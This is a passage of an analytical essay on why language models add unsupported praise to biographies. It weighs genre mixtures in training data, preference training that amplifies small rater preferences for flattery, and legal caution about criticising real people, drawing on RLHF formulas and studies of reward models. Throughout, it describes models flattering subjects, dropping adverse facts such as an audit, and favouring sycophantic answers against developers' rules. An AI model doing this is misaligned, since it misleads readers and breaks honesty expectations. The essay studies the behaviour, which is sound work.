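A request for a short biography doesn't specify the genre. The text could be for an encyclopedia, a company website or a conference programme, which differ in how much praise they contain. The topic doesn't determine the genre either. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats and found that the two were nearly independent. Their normalised mutual information was about 0.10, on a scale where 0 means the topic gives no information about the format and 1 means it fully determines the format. So knowing that Ellison is a water engineer probably does little to identify the right genre.

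One can treat the model's output as a mixture of the possible genres:

expected praise = Σ P(genre | prompt) × praise rate of the genre

The sum runs over all the genres, each weighted by P(genre | prompt), the probability that a text following this prompt belongs to that genre. The praise rate is the average number of praising sentences in every ten. The formula only requires the model's word probabilities to behave roughly as if they came from a mixture of genres, so the model needn't store genres as separate categories.

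Here are some invented figures for two requests, one for a biography for a company website and one for an encyclopedia entry.

| Genre | Praising sentences per ten | Weight for company website | Weight for encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press release | 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Encyclopedia | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| News | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The expected number of praising sentences per ten is then:

- company website: 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 1.71
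- encyclopedia: 0.1 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.73

The same model, with the same knowledge of Ellison, produces more than twice as much praise for the first request. In the encyclopedia entry, press releases have a weight of only 0.1 but contribute 0.3 of the 0.73. If that weight moved to the encyclopedia genre, the total would fall to 0.48, so a small chance of writing like a press release raises the amount of praise by about half.

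The weights can also change as the model writes, because each sentence it writes becomes part of the text it is continuing. Suppose the first sentence of the encyclopedia entry contains praise. The chance of that is 30% in a press release, 5% in an encyclopedia and 3% in news. Multiplying each chance by the genre's original weight gives 0.03, 0.04 and 0.003. These add up to 0.073, so the new weight of the press release is 0.03 ÷ 0.073, or about 0.41. The encyclopedia's weight falls to 0.55 and that of news to 0.04. The expected rate for the rest of the entry is then about 1.52 praising sentences per ten, roughly double the original 0.73.

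One stray "visionary" can make the next compliment more likely. If models work this way, unsupported praise should be concentrated in some biographies while many others stay plain, and an average rate would describe neither kind well.

The formula counts all praise, so one must still compare each compliment with the sources to find the unsupported ones. It also gives a weighted average, which can't be higher than the rate of the most promotional genre. If models asked for a press release wrote five praising sentences in ten where human publicists wrote three, the mixture of genres alone couldn't explain the difference.

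### From specific facts to generic importance

Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing, a volunteer editors' guide to spotting undisclosed chatbot text, offers a related explanation. Text on the internet usually describes famous people in positive, important-sounding language, while specific facts about any one of them are rare. A model that favours likely wording therefore tends to replace the unusual fact with something that would suit many people. In the guide's example, the inventor of the first train-coupling device becomes "a revolutionary titan of industry", a grander but less specific description.

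The editors call this regression to the mean. In statistics, the term usually means that extreme measurements tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. A simple average of human biographies would contain only an average amount of praise. To produce more praise than that, the model has to favour the most common wording over rarer alternatives.

Suppose a model has learned from 100 biographies of engineers. At the same point in the text, ten describe the engineer as "respected" and the other ninety each give a different detail. "Respected" is then ten times as likely as any single alternative. A model that chose words in proportion to their probability would write it 10% of the time, while one that always chose the most likely word would write it every time. Chatbots commonly work between these extremes, so they could praise people more often than the texts they learned from do. This would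 also let them exceed the ceiling in the mixture formula.

The explanation works best when a model writes about an obscure person from memory and has few specific facts. It works less well for the Ellison biography, because the notes gave the model specific facts. The biography kept the dates and the award and added "widely respected". But the two facts it dropped, the delay and the audit, are the kind that rarely appear in biographies of engineers.

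The guide's lists of words to watch include these:

- For exaggerated importance: "pivotal", "is a testament", "key turning point", "indelible mark" and "evolving landscape".
- For promotional language: "renowned", "groundbreaking", "vibrant", "exemplifies", "showcasing" and "commitment to".
- For claims that a subject is well known: "profiled in", "independent coverage", "written by a leading expert" and "active social media presence".

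Some of these can praise a person directly, as "renowned" does, and others praise by implication. One of the guide's examples, a draft article about a linguist, mentions several publications that cite the linguist's work and concludes that they illustrate a "lasting influence" on three fields. The citations show that other researchers used the work, but a handful is weak evidence of a lasting influence on even one field.

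The guide also says that models often adopt the tone of a press release when they write about people or companies, and that their output tends toward advertising even when the prompt asks for an encyclopedic style. The simplest version of the genre view does not easily explain this, since naming the genre should shift most of the weight to neutral writing. The mixture formula allows some publicity writing to remain, as in the encyclopedia example, but a strongly promotional encyclopedia entry would need another explanation.

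Many of the guide's examples are not about people but about things like a railway station, a statistics office and the origin of a town's name. Reluctance to criticise real people can't fully explain inflated language, because it gives a model no obvious reason to inflate a description of a railway station. Preference training could still be responsible, if judges liked grand descriptions of stations as well as of people.

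Editors compiled the guide from passages that caught their attention, which plain chatbot text is less likely to do. They didn't count how often each phrase occurs or compare chatbot articles with human ones on the same subjects. They rarely know what the prompt was, and some people who add articles to Wikipedia want them to be promotional. The guide describes its contents as "observations, not rules" and warns that human writing can have the same features.

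The lists also change as models change. *LLM writing is shallow and superficial*, which preserves the wording of September 2025, includes "watershed moment" and "continues to captivate" in its words to watch. Neither phrase is in the corresponding list from June 2026. According to the guide, older models such as GPT-4 were more blatantly positive, while newer ones are subtler and tend to avoid obvious superlatives. A model that no longer writes "renowned" may still praise people in words editors have not yet listed.

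### What the genre view predicts

If models learned from existing genres to praise people, base models should praise them even before preference training. Finding such praise would support the view but wouldn't prove that human writers were the source. Developers usually filter the web pages they train on. Wettig and colleagues describe one leading filter, DCLM-fasttext, which selects pages that resemble a reference collection consisting mostly of GPT-4 conversations. A base model trained on those pages could pick up some of a chatbot's style even from text that people wrote. More recent web pages may also include text written by chatbots.

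The amount of praise should also change with the genre that the user names. Given the same notes on Ellison, a model should praise Ellison most in a press release and much less in a news report. That result alone wouldn't favor the genre view over its rivals, because judges in preference training presumably also like press releases to sound like press releases. Comparing model writing with human writing is a stricter test. If two in ten sentences in model-written encyclopedia entries contain praise, but only one in twenty in human-written entries do, then something has added praise beyond what is normal for the genre.

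If the genre view is right, the type of praise should also vary by genre, with obituaries emphasizing devotion to family and company profiles emphasizing leadership. Words such as "love" and "family" in Li and colleagues' invented personas are closer to the vocabulary of obituaries than of business publicity. This fits the genre view, though the words may simply reflect what the models treated as typical of a person's life.

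If the genre view is right, unsupported praise should be strongest for people whom the training data covers mainly through their own publicity. For example, a regional executive might appear only on a company website, in two press releases and in a conference programme, so almost everything the model has learned about the executive is favourable. A senator with as many admirers also has opponents, investigative reporters and a long Wikipedia article. The model would therefore flatter the executive more, even though the senator has far more achievements to mention.

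The studies of Grokipedia can't settle this, because the politicians in them have plenty of critical coverage. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok writes in the voice of each politician's supporters. That would be a related effect, in which the tone for a particular person comes from friendly sources. A proper test of the prediction would compare people with similar records but different shares of friendly coverage. Fame alone would be a poor measure, since famous people often have more real achievements as well as more critics.

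Adverse facts in a prompt should also reduce praise. Press releases seldom mention a critical audit of their subject, while news reports often do. The notes on Ellison should therefore make publicity a somewhat less likely genre and news a more likely one, so a model that receives all four notes should write less praise than one that receives only the job and the award. If adding the audit didn't change the praise, proponents of the genre view would have to explain why such a strong clue made no difference.

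### Wikipedia and critical journalism are in the training data too

One objection is that models also learn from neutral and hostile writing. Wikipedia tells its editors to avoid promotional language, and newspapers publish a lot of criticism. It isn't clear why publicity should influence a model's tone more than these sources do.

There doesn't seem to be much more publicity than news in English web text. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) gives the sizes of the genres in a large collection of English web pages labelled by an automatic classifier. Advertisements and commercial sites account for about 421 billion tokens, news for about 404 billion, and descriptions of a thing or a person for another 781 billion. These groups may overlap because a page can have more than one label, and the descriptions could include both encyclopedia articles and flattering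 staff profiles. Much of the commercial text is presumably about products.

Wettig and colleagues note that developers often add selected sites such as Wikipedia to their training data, but that these additions are small compared with text from the open web. In one collection of 200 billion tokens, they counted about 18,500 sites with more than 1,000 pages each and 14.7 million sites with fewer. The smaller sites must vary enormously, but they probably include many company profiles, club newsletters and personal homepages.

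Filtering further changes the balance between praise and neutral or critical text, and it doesn't always reduce the share of praise. Myntti and colleagues trained small models of 1.71 billion parameters on individual genres and tested them on reasoning and knowledge. The model trained on advertising and commercial text did poorly, but the one trained on news also did worse than expected. The model trained on opinion, which includes reviews, opinion blogs and religious sermons, was fourth best. A developer who chose data by these results would remove a lot of advertising, but also a lot of neutral or critical reporting.

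Someone could come close to testing the genre view by giving each of these small models the opening "Marta Ellison is a water engineer who" and counting the compliments in the continuations. Myntti and colleagues measured only benchmark performance, so their results show that genre affects what a model can do, but not how it affects praise.

A better reply to the objection is that the mixture depends on the prompt and the person, not on the training data as a whole. Wikipedia and national newspapers cover only a small minority of people. For someone like Ellison, the relevant texts might be an employer's website and an award announcement, even if the training data includes many critical articles about presidents. This reply is persuasive for little-known people but much weaker for famous ones, and it doesn't explain why models use promotional wording when asked for a neutral encyclopedia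 entry.

This view also leaves open why a model would treat an unspecific request for a biography as a request for publicity. The pages a model first learned from needn't determine that default, because later training can change it. If judges consistently prefer warmer answers, preference training could raise the weight of the press release from 0.1 to 0.5 without teaching the model any new compliments. In the invented example, switching from the encyclopedia weights to the company website weights raises the expected praise from 0.73 to 1.71 sentences per ten. The model could therefore learn the phrases from existing genres and learn how often to use them from preference training.

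## The view that preference training adds the praise

A model may learn the word "visionary" from press releases, but according to the preference-training view, it uses the word in ordinary biographies because judges slightly favour praise.

The case is strongest when raters can't easily check what they read. Suppose a rater is choosing between two biographies of Marta Ellison without seeing the notes. The rater can't tell whether other engineers respect Ellison, but can tell which biography reads better. "A visionary, award-winning water engineer" sounds like the work of a professional writer, while "Ellison led a pipe replacement programme from 2009 to 2016" sounds like an entry on a form. A wrong date could lose the comparison if the rater looked it up, but a search is unlikely to contradict an unsupported compliment. A rater who has no wish to flatter Ellison and sincerely picks the better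 writing may therefore still reward praise.

The argument is weaker for summaries of short documents. With the four notes on the screen, the same rater could see within seconds that the praising version leaves out the audit. Few raters would check a 200-page report as carefully.

### From choices to rewards

To turn raters' choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on preference training, gives it in a form equivalent to this:

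P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

P(A beats B) is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B. The rewards r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. If they are equal, each answer wins half the time. If A's reward is higher by 0.5, A wins about 62% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, A wins about 88% of the time.

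Developers train the reward model by using the formula in reverse, adjusting the model's scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If raters chose the praising biography in 62 of 100 comparisons, and the biographies differed in no other way, the best-fitting gap in scores would be about 0.5. Because the reward model gives each answer a single score, the 38 choices of the plain version only make the praising version's advantage smaller.

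### How training amplifies a small preference

When the developers then train the language model to earn high rewards, they also penalise it for moving too far from where it started, because a model that pursues the reward without limit can end up writing repetitive or nonsensical text that happens to score well. They try to maximise this quantity:

average reward − β × KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for its answers have moved from the starting ones. It is zero if nothing has changed. The number β (beta) sets the size of the penalty, so a small β lets the reward change the model a lot. Lambert derives the best possible solution:

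π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x)

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the prompt, such as a request for a biography of Ellison, and y is one possible answer.
- π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the model gave that answer before preference training.
- π*(y|x) is the probability that it gives that answer afterwards, if the training works perfectly.
- r(x, y) is the answer's reward.
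- exp means e raised to the power in brackets.
- Z(x) is the sum of π_ref × exp(r ÷ β) over all possible answers. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

For a simple case, suppose the model can write only two biographies of Ellison. It starts by writing the praising one 30% of the time and the plain one 70% of the time. The praising version has a reward of 0.5, the plain version has a reward of 0, and β is 0.25. Then exp(0.5 ÷ 0.25) is about 7.39, and the calculation goes as follows:

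- praising version: 0.30 × 7.39 = 2.22
- plain version: 0.70 × 1 = 0.70
- Z(x): 2.22 + 0.70 = 2.92
- new probability of praise: 2.22 ÷ 2.92 = 0.76

The model now praises Ellison 76% of the time, although raters preferred the praising version in only 62% of comparisons. A smaller β makes the difference extreme. This table keeps the reward gap at 0.5 and varies the starting point and penalty.

| Praise before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.25 | After, β = 0.1 |
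|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 7% | 60% |
| 5% | 8% | 28% | 89% |
| 30% | 41% | 76% | 98% |

How often a trained model writes praise depends as much on the starting probability as on the reward. If an encyclopedia entry begins with a 5% chance of praise and a company profile with 30%, the same training (β = 0.25) raises them to 28% and 76%. Genre could therefore set the starting probability, while raters' taste determines how far it rises. A reward can't create praise that the model would never have written, because the formula multiplies the starting probability, which in that case is zero.

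These results assume ideal training, but real training only approximates the formula, and the values of β are illustrative. Lambert notes that other models now write many of the example answers that the starting model has learned from, so some of the 30% could also come from an earlier model's preference training.

#### When the average reward misleads

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result. They study models that agree with users' false beliefs, but the proof covers any trait that an answer either has or lacks. Under ideal training, the trait becomes more common exactly when the answers that have it have a higher average value of exp(r ÷ β) than the answers that lack it. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of Lambert's β.)

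Praising biographies can meet this condition even if their average reward is lower than a plain one's. For example, a model might write any of ten equally likely praising biographies of Ellison, or one plain one. Nine of the ten are tasteful, and each beats the plain version 60% of the time, which gives it a reward advantage of about 0.41. The tenth is so gushing that it wins only 2% of the time, a disadvantage of about 3.89. On average, the praising versions score slightly lower than the plain one. But if their combined probability starts at 30% and β is 0.25, training raises it to about 66%. Training almost eliminates the gushing version and makes each of the other nine about five times as likely relative to the plain one.

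Raters who dislike obvious flattery could therefore still train a model to praise people more often, in milder words. That would fit what Wikipedia's editors have observed, that newer chatbots avoid blatant superlatives but remain positive in subtler ways.

The same mechanism can also reduce a behavior. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Shapira and colleagues then generated several new responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses increased agreement on the questions where agreeing responses had scored higher on average, and reduced it on the rest. If raters disliked praise in biographies, preference training would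 remove it in the same way, so the view depends on raters preferring biographies with praise.

### What readers prefer

Readers generally prefer positive answers. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous chatbots. For Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a language model sorted the chatbots' answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, close to the 62% in the worked example. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative.

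This doesn't show that voters prefer biographies with more praise. The classifier's instructions were to judge how the chatbot expressed itself and ignore how positive the subject matter was. A plain biography would count as positive if the chatbot presented it cheerfully, and a sober text calling Ellison visionary might count as neutral. The comparison is also observational, as Arena acknowledges, and cheerful answers may have been better in other ways.

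Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* (2026) tries to separate the quality of an answer from its surface appeal. Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, collected about 50,000 decisive votes on 51 models from people in Britain and the United States. Language models scored the conversations for traits such as effectiveness, length and sycophancy. People chose a more effective answer that was neither longer nor more flattering about 2.5 times as often as they chose a less effective answer that was longer or more flattering.

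Voters still slightly favored flattery. An answer that scored one standard deviation higher for sycophancy than its rival had 33% higher odds of winning. Much of this came from differences between models, and after adjusting for each model's strength, Prolific found an increase of 12% to 13%. Prolific warns that a reward model trained on the raw votes would learn the larger effect.

These figures suggest a more modest version of the worked example. If a praising biography had 13% higher odds of beating a plain one, the reward gap would be about 0.12, and training with β = 0.25 would raise praise from 30% to 41%. With the unadjusted figure of 33% higher odds, praise would rise to 57%. Both calculations use figures measured for a different behaviour. Prolific labels the trait "sycophancy / ungrounded praise" but describes the effect as people rewarding agreement with themselves. A reader may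 enjoy that much more than praise of a water engineer.

Developers can also counteract the effect. Prolific found almost no relationship between how new a model was and how sycophantic it was, so repeated rounds of preference training don't inevitably make models more flattering.

### Training on positive reactions

The simplest demonstration that rewards can change a model's tone, now mainly of historical interest, is Anand and Getzen's *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?* (2024). It used GPT-2, a small early language model, adapted to film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the reward, so the model received a higher reward for sounding more positive. Its average sentiment on new prompts rose from 0.27 to 0.80, while its parameters barely changed. Because the experiment rewarded positivity directly, it doesn't show whether ordinary readers' choices would have the same effect.

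In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a user would put a heart, called a "Love" reaction, on a response from the Meta AI chatbot. Users do so for about one message in a thousand. The team then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in how much weight the predicted hearts had in the reward. The weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) were the same in all three. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

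| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in length | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | +1% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −2% | 2.8% |

The training made the responses more positive in tone, as measured by a sentiment classifier, and Han and colleagues noticed more cheerfulness and exclamation marks when they read them. Length is a common confounder in this kind of research, because raters may favour longer answers, which also have more room for kind words, but here it hardly changed. Since the versions were otherwise trained alike, the added reward almost certainly caused the change in tone.

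The increase in "bye" is an example of amplification. In the data used to train the reward model, messages containing the word were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, probably because people often give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the most heavily trained version of the model, the word became about four times as common, and the model sometimes said goodbye for no reason. A word like "visionary" could spread in the same way if it often appeared in answers that people liked for other reasons.

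Han and colleagues also found that the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so it would do little to discourage an unsupported compliment. But they measured general tone, not praise of people, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where many of the kind words would be for the user.

### Where reward models and AI judges differ from people

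Even if people have no preference for praise, a reward model might exaggerate a weak pattern in their choices. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) looked for such exaggeration in five traits: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. The title refers to flattery of the user, such as an answer about exercise that compliments the user on an "insightful question".

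To isolate each trait, Bharadwaj and colleagues built counterfactual pairs, two versions of an answer that ideally differ only in that trait. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to strengthen the trait, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other and not with the original, because accidental effects of rewriting, such as smoother grammar, would then have appeared on only one side of the comparison.

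Three people judged each of the 100 pairs made for each trait. The models' choices differed from the human majority's 39.4% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for random choice. The rate was over 50% for vagueness and jargon. Across the five traits, having more of a trait correlated slightly negatively with people's preferences (−0.12 on average) but positively with a reward model's scores (+0.36).

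The reward models chose the sycophantic answer about as often as people did. The AI judges Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose it roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who replaced human raters with these judges could therefore introduce a preference that the raters didn't have.

Vagueness may be a closer parallel to unsupported praise of third parties. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements escape penalties because they are harder to prove false. "Widely respected" is hard to disprove in the same way, and a sentence such as "Ellison has made wide-ranging contributions to water infrastructure" is both vague and complimentary. But Bharadwaj and colleagues tested vagueness with questions about research on language technology, so their results don't show how reward models score vague praise of a person.

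Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models. They took existing comparisons in which neither answer had a given trait, such as vagueness or jargon, added the trait to the answer that raters had rejected, and trained the reward model to prefer the other answer. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with drops of 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. Their performance on a general reward-model test barely changed.

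For sycophancy, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4% after retraining. The sample was small, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 19, and retraining may not have increased disagreement at all. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the rise to overcorrection, because the reward models had already chosen sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did.

Written instructions don't reliably remove an AI judge's preference for flattery either. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma judged answers using Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The researchers fitted a reward model that gives each named trait its own weight, and the weight for sycophancy was positive. Both results suggest that AI judges can introduce biases of their own, although Shapira and colleagues regard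 AI feedback and explicit rules as promising ways to avoid inheriting human raters' biases.

### How reward models score other people

There is less evidence on how reward models score descriptions of third parties, and it doesn't suggest a general preference for kindness. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten publicly available reward models on the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every token in each model's vocabulary, about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, as an answer. One model gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope". In general, the reward models distinguished more finely between positive words than between negative ones.

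This difference reversed when Christian and colleagues asked a negative question instead, so the reward depends on what the prompt asks for. Positive words might get a higher reward in answers to "Why is Marta Ellison important?" but not in answers to "What went wrong with the pipe programme?"

The reward models also gave low scores to some words for groups of people, including "Jews" and "Black people". Christian and colleagues suggest that this may be a side effect of training models to avoid harmful text, which could teach them to associate the names of groups with abuse. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) likewise found that reward models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes. A reward model that favoured any pleasant description of other people shouldn't give low scores to the names of groups or reward harmful stereotypes.

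But a score for a group's name or a stereotype may not predict the score for an individual's biography well. Neither study compares a plain and a praising account of the same person with the same facts in both, which would be the most relevant comparison.

### The absent person gives no feedback

The main objection to the preference-training view is that third parties can't reward a chatbot for praising them, as users can. A user who is told that their business plan is brilliant may enjoy it and click the heart. Ellison isn't in the conversation, so any reward for calling Ellison visionary must depend on the taste of the reader, who may not care how a stranger is described.

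The objection refutes the simplest version of the view, that models flatter third parties for exactly the same reason they flatter users. Readers could still prefer praise for several other reasons.

One possible explanation is that readers treat praise as a sign of good writing, as in the opening example. If so, praise should influence readers less when they know the subject or have the sources. It should also influence them less when the plain version is equally well written, because the compliments would no longer be the only sign of polish.

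Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may also favour an answer because it matches what they already believe, and that this effect should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers. A rater who admires a senator may prefer a flattering biography, while one who dislikes the senator may prefer a critical one. The model would then learn to praise people whom most raters admire, but raters would have no such reason to favour praise of Ellison. If the raters leaned left, this could help explain why the models Rozado tested wrote more positively about public figures on the left, though the training data could have the same effect.

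Warmth towards users could also carry over to the people a model writes about. A reward model gives one score to a whole answer. If it has learned from thousands of friendly conversations that warm words score well, it may not distinguish between warmth towards the user and warmth towards the subject of a biography. In that case, developers who reduced flattery of users should also see less praise in biographies, even if they never trained the model on biographies.

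The browser summaries that Xia and colleagues studied are hard to reconcile with the view that preference training rewards warm words everywhere. Companies presumably use preference training on the models behind those browsers, yet the summaries lost political praise much more often than they gained it.

A defender of the view can reply that rewards depend on the task, because readers want news summaries to be dry and biographies to be warm. Christian and colleagues' results reversed between positive and negative questions, which makes this plausible. But the reply brings the view much closer to the genre view, since raters presumably learned what a biography should sound like from the same kinds of text the models learned from.

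## The view that models avoid criticising real people and write for the requester

The third explanation for unsupported praise is that developers' rules and training suppress criticism of real people more than compliments, and that a model tends to write the favourable biography the requester probably wants. This explanation starts from the fact that a company may face a lawsuit if its chatbot falsely accuses someone of theft, but has little to fear if the chatbot falsely calls the same person a visionary. For Marta Ellison, the suppression of criticism would account for the missing audit, and writing for the requester would account for "visionary".

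### Lawsuits over false accusations

Defamation law protects people against false statements of fact that damage their reputations. An unearned compliment doesn't damage its subject's reputation, and a word like "visionary" is closer to opinion than to fact.

The early lawsuits over what chatbots said about real people all concern accusations. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist hadn't believed the claim and ChatGPT warned users that it could make mistakes. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025, saying that its chatbot had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Meta settled that August, and Starbuck sued Google over other statements in October. Even winning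 such a case takes time and money, so these suits gave developers a reason to want fewer accusations, but not fewer compliments.

But the audit of Ellison's records is in the notes, and accurately repeating a true criticism carries much less legal risk than inventing one. The legal incentive explains the omission only if training discourages accurate criticism along with invented criticism. That could easily happen, because a rater who hasn't seen the notes may mark down any mention of the audit to be safe.

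### What the developers' rules contain

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists three goals behind it, including maintaining the company's "license to operate". The *Model Spec* (2025) ties this goal to protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. The goals aren't instructions to the model, but they help settle how ambiguous rules apply, which is one way models could become cautious about real people.

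Users can override the defaults but not the hard rules, which cover such things as catastrophic risks and breaking the law. Among the defaults, truthfulness and objectivity hold unless someone explicitly asks for something else, while tone can change in response to hints. If a user mentions with obvious affection that Ellison is about to retire, then asks for a biography, the model may write more warmly, but it shouldn't change its account of the facts. The word "visionary" is harder to classify, because it could be a matter of tone, which a hint is enough to justify, or a claim about Ellison, which the user has to ask for.

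OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand what people intend when their instructions don't explicitly cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection describes how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. Under another part, models should consider the circumstances of people affected by their work, who could include the subject of a biography.

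In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the old and new versions similar overall, but notes that the description of the highest-level rules now puts more emphasis on exposing private information and breaking laws. The new version also criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what a person "really" wants. Adding "visionary" to a biography because the user would probably enjoy it looks like the first fault and perhaps the second.

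A smaller change may also affect biographies. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A request for a biography of "the widely respected Marta Ellison" contains an unsupported premise if the four notes are the only evidence.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models discourages sycophancy too. The January 2026 version lets Claude choose what to emphasise and frame things compassionately, as long as it doesn't mislead anyone. A compassionate biography of Ellison might mention the audit briefly, near the end. Claude could leave it out altogether only if that wouldn't give the reader a false impression, and here I think it would.

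The documented rules, as written, should reduce unsupported praise because they favour objectivity and oppose flattery. The view therefore also depends on the assumption that, in practice, training enforces the rules against harmful accusations more strictly than the rules against flattery.

There is good evidence that models break the rules against flattery. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic although the Spec prohibited this. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, in part because training can teach unintended behaviour. The problem lasted, as Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a change to GPT-6, made on the same day as the new Spec, to reduce "overly flattering language" for people using free ChatGPT and the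 cheaper Go plan.

This is only half of what the assumption requires. Showing that enforcement is lopsided would require comparable figures on how often models wrongly accuse people and how often they withhold criticism that the sources support.

### Guessing what the requester wants

People rarely ask for a biography of an obscure engineer such as Ellison out of curiosity. The requester might be a colleague preparing a retirement party, a conference organiser or Ellison, all of whom would probably welcome a favourable account. An investigative reporter might also ask, but would be more likely to say what they were investigating.

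A model could favour praise even if most requesters didn't want it. Let p be the probability that the requester wants a favourable biography. Suppose that a plain biography loses four points of satisfaction with such a person, while a favourable one loses one point with anybody else. The favourable biography then has the smaller expected loss whenever

4p > 1 − p

which is true when p is above 0.2. The points are invented, but the imbalance is plausible. A proud daughter may be hurt by a cold account of her mother's career, while a stranger can skip over "visionary" with mild irritation. Preference training could teach a model to act on this imbalance even if no developer ever wrote a rule about it.

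#### Reference letters

A request for a reference letter is almost an explicit request for praise, because a lukewarm reference can keep the candidate from getting a job. In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) studied letters written by ChatGPT and Alpaca, a small open model. Both models are now obsolete, but the study is still useful because the researchers tried to separate what the models invented from what they were told.

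In a preliminary experiment, ChatGPT wrote 120 letters from prompts that gave little more than a name, gender, age and occupation. One prompt asked for a letter for Kelly, a 22-year-old female student at the University of California, Los Angeles. ChatGPT credited her with "exceptional academic performance" and excellent interpersonal skills. Given a similar prompt about a male student called Joseph, it described him as "a natural leader". Neither prompt mentioned grades or other achievements, so the praise was unsupported.

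For the main experiment, Wan and colleagues changed the names and genders in Wikipedia biographies to make male and female versions of the same life. They then asked the models to write reference letters based on these biographies, and kept 6,028 usable letters from ChatGPT and 4,228 from Alpaca. One classifier labelled each sentence as positive or not, and another identified "agentic" sentences, which present the person as someone who leads, influences others or takes the initiative.

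Letters for men had a higher share of both kinds of sentence. The difference in positivity was clear for ChatGPT but weak for Alpaca (p = 0.07), while the difference in agency was clear for both. These are statements about statistical significance, which a large sample can produce from a small gap. The size of the gap, in standard deviations, is roughly

t × √(2 ÷ n)

where t is the test statistic and n is the number of letters for each gender. If half of ChatGPT's letters were for men and the two groups varied equally, the gap was about 0.15 standard deviations for positivity (t = 5.93) and 0.27 for agency (t = 10.47). Both are small, though they could matter to a selection committee choosing between two similar candidates.

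Wan and colleagues looked for invented content with an entailment model, which classifies whether one text follows from another. They compared each sentence of a letter with the whole biography and counted it as invented if it didn't follow. They then checked whether the invented sentences were positive more often than the letter's sentences overall.

For men, the invented sentences were more positive than the full letter with both ChatGPT and Alpaca. For women, the researchers tested only whether the invented sentences were less positive, because they were looking for harm to female candidates. The p-values were 1.00 for ChatGPT and 0.99 for Alpaca. In a one-sided test, values that close to 1 mean that the difference ran strongly the other way, so the invented sentences were apparently more positive for women too. That result is more relevant to unsupported praise than the gap between the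 sexes is.

This comes closer to measuring unsupported praise than most of the studies of tone, because it checks the text against a source. But it still overcounts, because it includes conventional sentences such as "I recommend her without hesitation", which don't follow from any biography but which every reference letter needs in some form. Some of the extra positivity in the invented sentences must come from these conventional openings and closings. A sentence such as "Her collaborative spirit has earned her the admiration of everyone she works with" is different, because it makes a claim about the candidate that somebody would have to know to be true.

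The gender gap is weak evidence that models write for the requester, who wanted a good letter in either case. Wan and colleagues note that social scientists have found a similar gap in letters by human referees, so the models may have learned it from such letters. The gap may also have shrunk, since Nghiem and colleagues found almost none in newer models' summaries of CVs. But CV summaries aren't reference letters, so repeating the 2023 experiment exactly with current models would be better evidence.

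### The developer's own preferences

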